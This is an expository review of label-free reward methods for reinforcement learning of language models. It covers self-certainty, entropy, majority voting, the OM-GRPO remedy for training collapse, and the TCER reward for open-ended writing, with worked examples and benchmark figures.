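Training can also collapse without a shared network. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on rewards from separate process reward models, without an answer key. With two of these models, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from about 53% to 2.2% and 0% within 40 steps. With a third, it rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by step 20 but was at zero around step 40. Repeating the LaSeR experiment with a separate copy of the network as the grader would show how much the sharing contributes.

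### Three rewards without labels

LaSeR's score depends on labels even when it is the policy's only reward. Other methods use no labels, and Ye and colleagues compared three of them.

Self-certainty is the reward in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which calls its method Intuitor. As Ye and colleagues describe it, a solution earns more if the policy gives the whole text a higher likelihood. The simplest reward of this kind is the log-probability:

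$$r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The second reward, from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), favours low entropy in the final answer $z$:

$$r(x,y) = -\sum_{t \in z} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid s_t)\log \pi(v \mid s_t)$$

If the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy at that position is 0.33. If the two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69, so the reward is lower.

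The third is majority voting, which *TTRL* (2025) applies to the unlabelled problems of a test. The policy writes a group of solutions, and each earns

$$r_i = \mathbb{1}\big[z_i = \text{the most common answer in the group}\big]$$

If five of eight solutions give the answer 12, those five earn 1 and the others 0, whether or not 12 is right.

None of these rewards adds new information about correctness. They can help only because the answers a model gives confidently or repeatedly are more often right than its other answers.

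### How rewarding probability sharpens a distribution

The formula for the optimal policy shows what such a reward does. Suppose the reward is an answer's log-probability under the reference model. Then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Training raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to one. When β is 1, the power is 2. The table applies this to two invented problems, each with three possible answers.

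| Starting probability of the right answer | Starting probabilities of the wrong answers | Right answer after training, β = 1 | Right answer after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.996 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.004 |

Training keeps the answers in the same order of probability but concentrates probability on the most probable one. If 70 of 100 problems were like the first row and 30 like the second, training with β at 0.1 would raise average accuracy from 44% to about 70% without any labels. If only 20 were like the first row and 80 like the second, accuracy would fall from 34% to about 20%.

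Without a KL penalty, the policy puts all its probability on the top choice, as *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* proves for single tokens. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that training a model on rewards computed from the model itself makes it converge towards a sharper version of its initial distribution.

The sharpening is stronger if the reward comes from the current policy, because the reward changes with the policy. Suppose each round reaches its optimum and the next round uses the new log-probabilities as the reward, with the same reference model throughout. If the current policy is proportional to the reference model's probabilities raised to the power $e$, the next policy has the power $1 + e/\beta$. Over many rounds, the power approaches 2 if β is 2, but grows without limit if β is 1 or below, a range that includes the 0.005 Ye and colleagues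 used.

The log-probability of a text also differs from the probability of its final answer. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 60% of the time, through 100 equally likely solutions, and a wrong one 40% of the time, through ten equally likely solutions. Each right solution has probability 0.006, and each wrong one has probability 0.04. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers the chance of a right answer from 60% to 18%. Majority voting avoids this error because it counts all solutions with the same answer together.

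### Early gains

Ye and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight solutions per problem. The table gives average accuracy in percent on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Starting model | Before | Self-certainty | Low entropy | Majority vote | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 29.8 | 33.5 | 32.6 | 35.6 |
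| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 28.4 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 41.4 | 43.9 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, each label-free reward achieved about four fifths of the gain from true labels. On Llama, where true labels gave a smaller gain, majority voting achieved about the same fraction of it. This is a strong result for rewards that use no outside judgement of correctness, especially since the models trained only on mathematics problems but were tested on other subjects too.

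The Qwen results warrant some caution because random rewards have also raised a Qwen model's accuracy considerably, and Ye and colleagues report no random-reward run. The majority-vote result on Llama is more convincing, since random rewards did little to improve Llama models in earlier work. Self-certainty and low entropy also did little to improve Llama in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

The comparison also used labels to choose checkpoints. When a run later collapsed, Ye and colleagues reported the checkpoint that scored best on a validation set with known answers. A developer without answers wouldn't know when to stop training. But a few hundred labelled problems might be enough to decide that, far fewer than the 7,500 that training with true labels requires.

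On newer problems, the label-free versions were at most about half as accurate as the version trained on true labels. Ye and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-7B versions on three competitions published after that model's release. The version trained on true labels averaged 4.2% accuracy, compared with 2.2% for majority voting, 1.9% for self-certainty and 1.6% for low entropy. These scores are so low that a few problems could change the comparison.

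If training sharpens the distribution, a model should lose some answers it previously gave only occasionally. One test is to count a problem as solved if any of several attempts is right. By this measure, with 4 to 16 attempts per problem on five mathematics benchmarks, Llama solved 46.3% before training. It solved between 42.1% and 42.8% after training with the three label-free rewards, compared with 45.5% after training with true labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose from 56.8% to between 60.3% and 62.6%, so the loss isn't universal.

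The effect is easiest to see when a model trains on the test problems. Before training, Llama solved 7 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 at least once in 16 attempts, and 6.9% of its individual attempts were right. After training by majority vote, it solved two problems on every attempt and never solved the other 28. On GSM8K, where the majority answer is more often right, the same method raised the accuracy of individual attempts from 68.8% to 85.8%.

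### Later collapse

With longer training, self-certainty and majority voting both failed. Under self-certainty, the policy generated repetitive text with high confidence, its entropy approached zero, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose steeply. Under majority voting, the policy moved towards a single answer for every problem.

Ye and colleagues tracked the second failure on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. By the last 50 steps, nearly every solution ended with the answer 1, which is correct for about 2.4% of the problems. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while the average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. The maximum reward is apparently 2, with one point for matching the vote and one for a readable format, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

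Voting over more solutions doesn't correct the error when a wrong answer is the model's most likely one. It reduces random noise, but it also makes that answer more likely to win. For example, if a wrong answer has a 60% chance and the right one 40%, the wrong answer wins about 73% of votes among nine solutions, and a larger share as the number of solutions grows. Ye and colleagues raised the number of solutions from 8 to 64 in a version of the training protected against collapse. Average accuracy stayed at 34.4%, although each step took five times as long.

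A better starting model delays the failure. Trained with majority voting, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3% on the validation problems to a peak of 79.8%, then fell to 75.1% by the end of ten passes through the data. Weaker starting models were more likely to collapse under the same training.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes the same pattern of early success and later collapse. It uses the training step at which a model collapses to measure the model's prior, and reports that this step predicts how much the model gains from reinforcement learning. If so, a label-free run could help a developer choose a starting model even though the run will collapse.

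The same work reports that small datasets prevent collapse and describes training on the test problems as a safe application. One possible reason is that the model quickly settles on answers specific to each small set of problems. Once all its solutions to a problem agree, they provide no signal for further training on that problem. But avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee improvement. In Ye and colleagues' test-time experiment, Llama's average over single and repeated attempts fell from 36.9% to 35.1%.

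It also finds that incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning. This may be partly because a wrong vote still gives many solutions the correct reward. Suppose three of eight solutions share a wrong answer, one is right and the other four each give a different wrong answer. The vote wrongly rewards three solutions and wrongly rejects one, but it correctly rejects the other four.

### Why the final answer changes first

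A KL penalty ought to slow such a collapse, but Ye and colleagues argue that it also directs the collapse towards the final answer. Their penalty adds up a cost for every token:

$$\phi = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi$ are the token's probabilities under the reference model and the policy. The penalty is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. Its average over tokens sampled from the policy at a position equals the KL divergence at that position.

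The vote depends only on the final answer, which is often one or two tokens long. Suppose the policy raises the probability of "1" at the answer position from 2% to 98%. The divergence at that position is about 3.7, so with β at 0.005 the penalty is about 0.02, while the reward for agreeing with the majority is 1. If the policy instead changes 300 tokens of reasoning, a divergence of only 0.2 per token adds up to 60, and the penalty is 0.30. Changing only the answer therefore gets the same reward with a penalty about 16 times smaller.

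Ye and colleagues make this argument qualitatively, and it explains only a tendency. A policy might also redirect a solution by changing a few reasoning tokens, which would add little divergence too. But their measurements agree with the argument. Under majority voting, the divergence rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. In one solution, the policy correctly derived that two asymptotes sum to −5/3, then answered 1.

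Ye and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why the same answer spreads to unrelated problems, which the penalty doesn't explain. In the model, each answer has a bias that raises its logit on every problem. If "1" gets a few more votes than other answers, training increases its bias. "1" then becomes more likely on every problem and gets more votes. Near the end, when seven of eight solutions agree, the eighth has an advantage of about −2.65, even if it is the only correct one. Once all eight agree, nothing moves the policy away from that answer.

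### Removing the reward from the answer tokens

Ye and colleagues' remedy, OM-GRPO, still uses the vote to reward solutions but blocks that reward's effect on the final answer's tokens, so the policy can increase its reward only through the reasoning before the answer. The reward is also a fraction instead of a yes or no. If five of eight solutions agree, each of the five receives 0.625.

OM-GRPO also improves the vote. The policy reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short final answer for each pair, without new reasoning. Eight solutions form 56 ordered pairs, which add 56 votes to the original 8, for a total of 64. This is much faster than generating 64 full solutions, and the trained model was slightly more accurate.

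With these changes, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% on the nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for true labels and 41.4% for ordinary majority voting. More importantly, training was more stable. Qwen3-14B-Base reached 80.6% on the validation problems and ended at 80.3%, whereas ordinary voting had lost its gain by the end of training. When Ye and colleagues removed only the block on the answer tokens, training collapsed again. With partial blocking, training remained stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, got gradually worse at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

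Ye and colleagues prove that blocking the answer tokens stops the reward from acting on them directly. They say the proof also shows that this forces the policy to improve its reasoning, but it doesn't rule out reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer, since a sentence such as "so the answer must be 1" would be outside the blocked part. The experiments provide better evidence. An evaluator that saw only the problem and the reasoning judged that the reasoning supported the final answer in 80% of cases with OM-GRPO and 50% with ordinary voting.

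The sharpening calculation also treats each problem separately, whereas training a network on one problem changes its answers to others. Ye and colleagues followed 3,795 problems that a model had failed in all eight first attempts. During OM-GRPO training, it solved about 65% of them at least once. Some of these successes must come from having more attempts, since a model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row two thirds of the time. But the average success rate on these problems reached about 49%, which more attempts alone wouldn't explain. Rewarding agreement on easier problems may therefore teach the model methods that also work on harder ones.

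### Open-ended writing

Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't suit essays or stories. Confidence rewards can still be computed for these, but the most probable text is seldom the best. When Ye and colleagues used the low-entropy reward to train a model on writing tasks, it soon answered almost every request with three dots. This is an extreme case of the triviality bias that *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* describes, in which a policy rewarded for probable tokens drifts towards common phrases and loses variety.

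That study's correction, TCER, uses two fixed models. The generalist $\pi_b$ is an ordinary language model, and the specialist $\pi_s$ is the same model after fine-tuning on high-quality writing. Each token that the policy writes earns

$$r_t = \log \pi_s + k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

with $k$ at 3 and λ at 2. The first term is the endogenous reward in its simplest form. The second adds the specialist's log-ratio, which is positive for tokens that good writing made more likely, and its weight shrinks as a token becomes more predictable. The table applies the formula to three invented tokens.

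| Token | Specialist's probability | Generalist's probability | Log-probability alone | TCER reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Typical of good writing | 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.20 | 1.43 |
| Equally likely in both | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

The corrected reward favours tokens typical of good writing instead of the predictable tokens that log-probability alone favours. The reward for a whole text is the average over its tokens, so length alone doesn't lower it.

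The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of 20,000 writing samples and used the prompts from the other half for reinforcement learning. Language models judged the results on nine writing measures. The average score was 63.2 for the original model and 72.3 after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on log-probability alone raised the average to 74.2, and TCER raised it to 75.9. The uncorrected reward was therefore useful despite triviality bias. It improved eight of the nine measures and raised the average by 1.9 points, slightly more than the 1.7 points that TCER's correction added.

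A separate test of 10,000 texts measured the bias directly. Three language models picked out the best sentences in each text. These had a slightly lower average log-probability than ordinary sentences (−1.11 against −1.08) but a higher average TCER reward (−0.80 against −0.93). When the researchers used each reward to select as many sentences from a text as the models had picked, they recovered 20.7% of the models' choices with log-probability and 35.8% with TCER.

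Both scoring models stay fixed during training, so the policy can't change how it is scored, as it could in LaSeR. The policy's entropy still fell under both rewards, but more slowly under TCER. A fixed score can have other weaknesses. A token with a probability of 0.01 under the specialist and 0.0001 under the generalist would score almost 9, so the formula could in principle favour rare words that fine-tuning made much more common. Removing either the log-ratio's weight or the log-probability term gave worse results than using log-probability alone. Without the log-probability term, the average was 68.3, lower than with fine-tuning alone.

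Outside information enters the training in two places, although the study describes its gains as free of external supervision. People chose the high-quality texts used to fine-tune the specialist, and each group of eight sampled texts also includes a reference text from the dataset. Leaving out the reference text lowered the average only from 75.9 to 75.2. The specialist matters more, because there would be no log-ratio without its fine-tuning.

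TCER also helped in mathematics, where the groups included reference solutions. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 44.1% on six benchmarks. Rewarding log-probability alone raised this to 48.9%, and TCER raised it to 50.2%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 30.9% to 31.9% with log-probability alone and to 33.6% with TCER. As in Ye and colleagues' experiments, log-probability alone improved the Qwen model much more than the Llama model.
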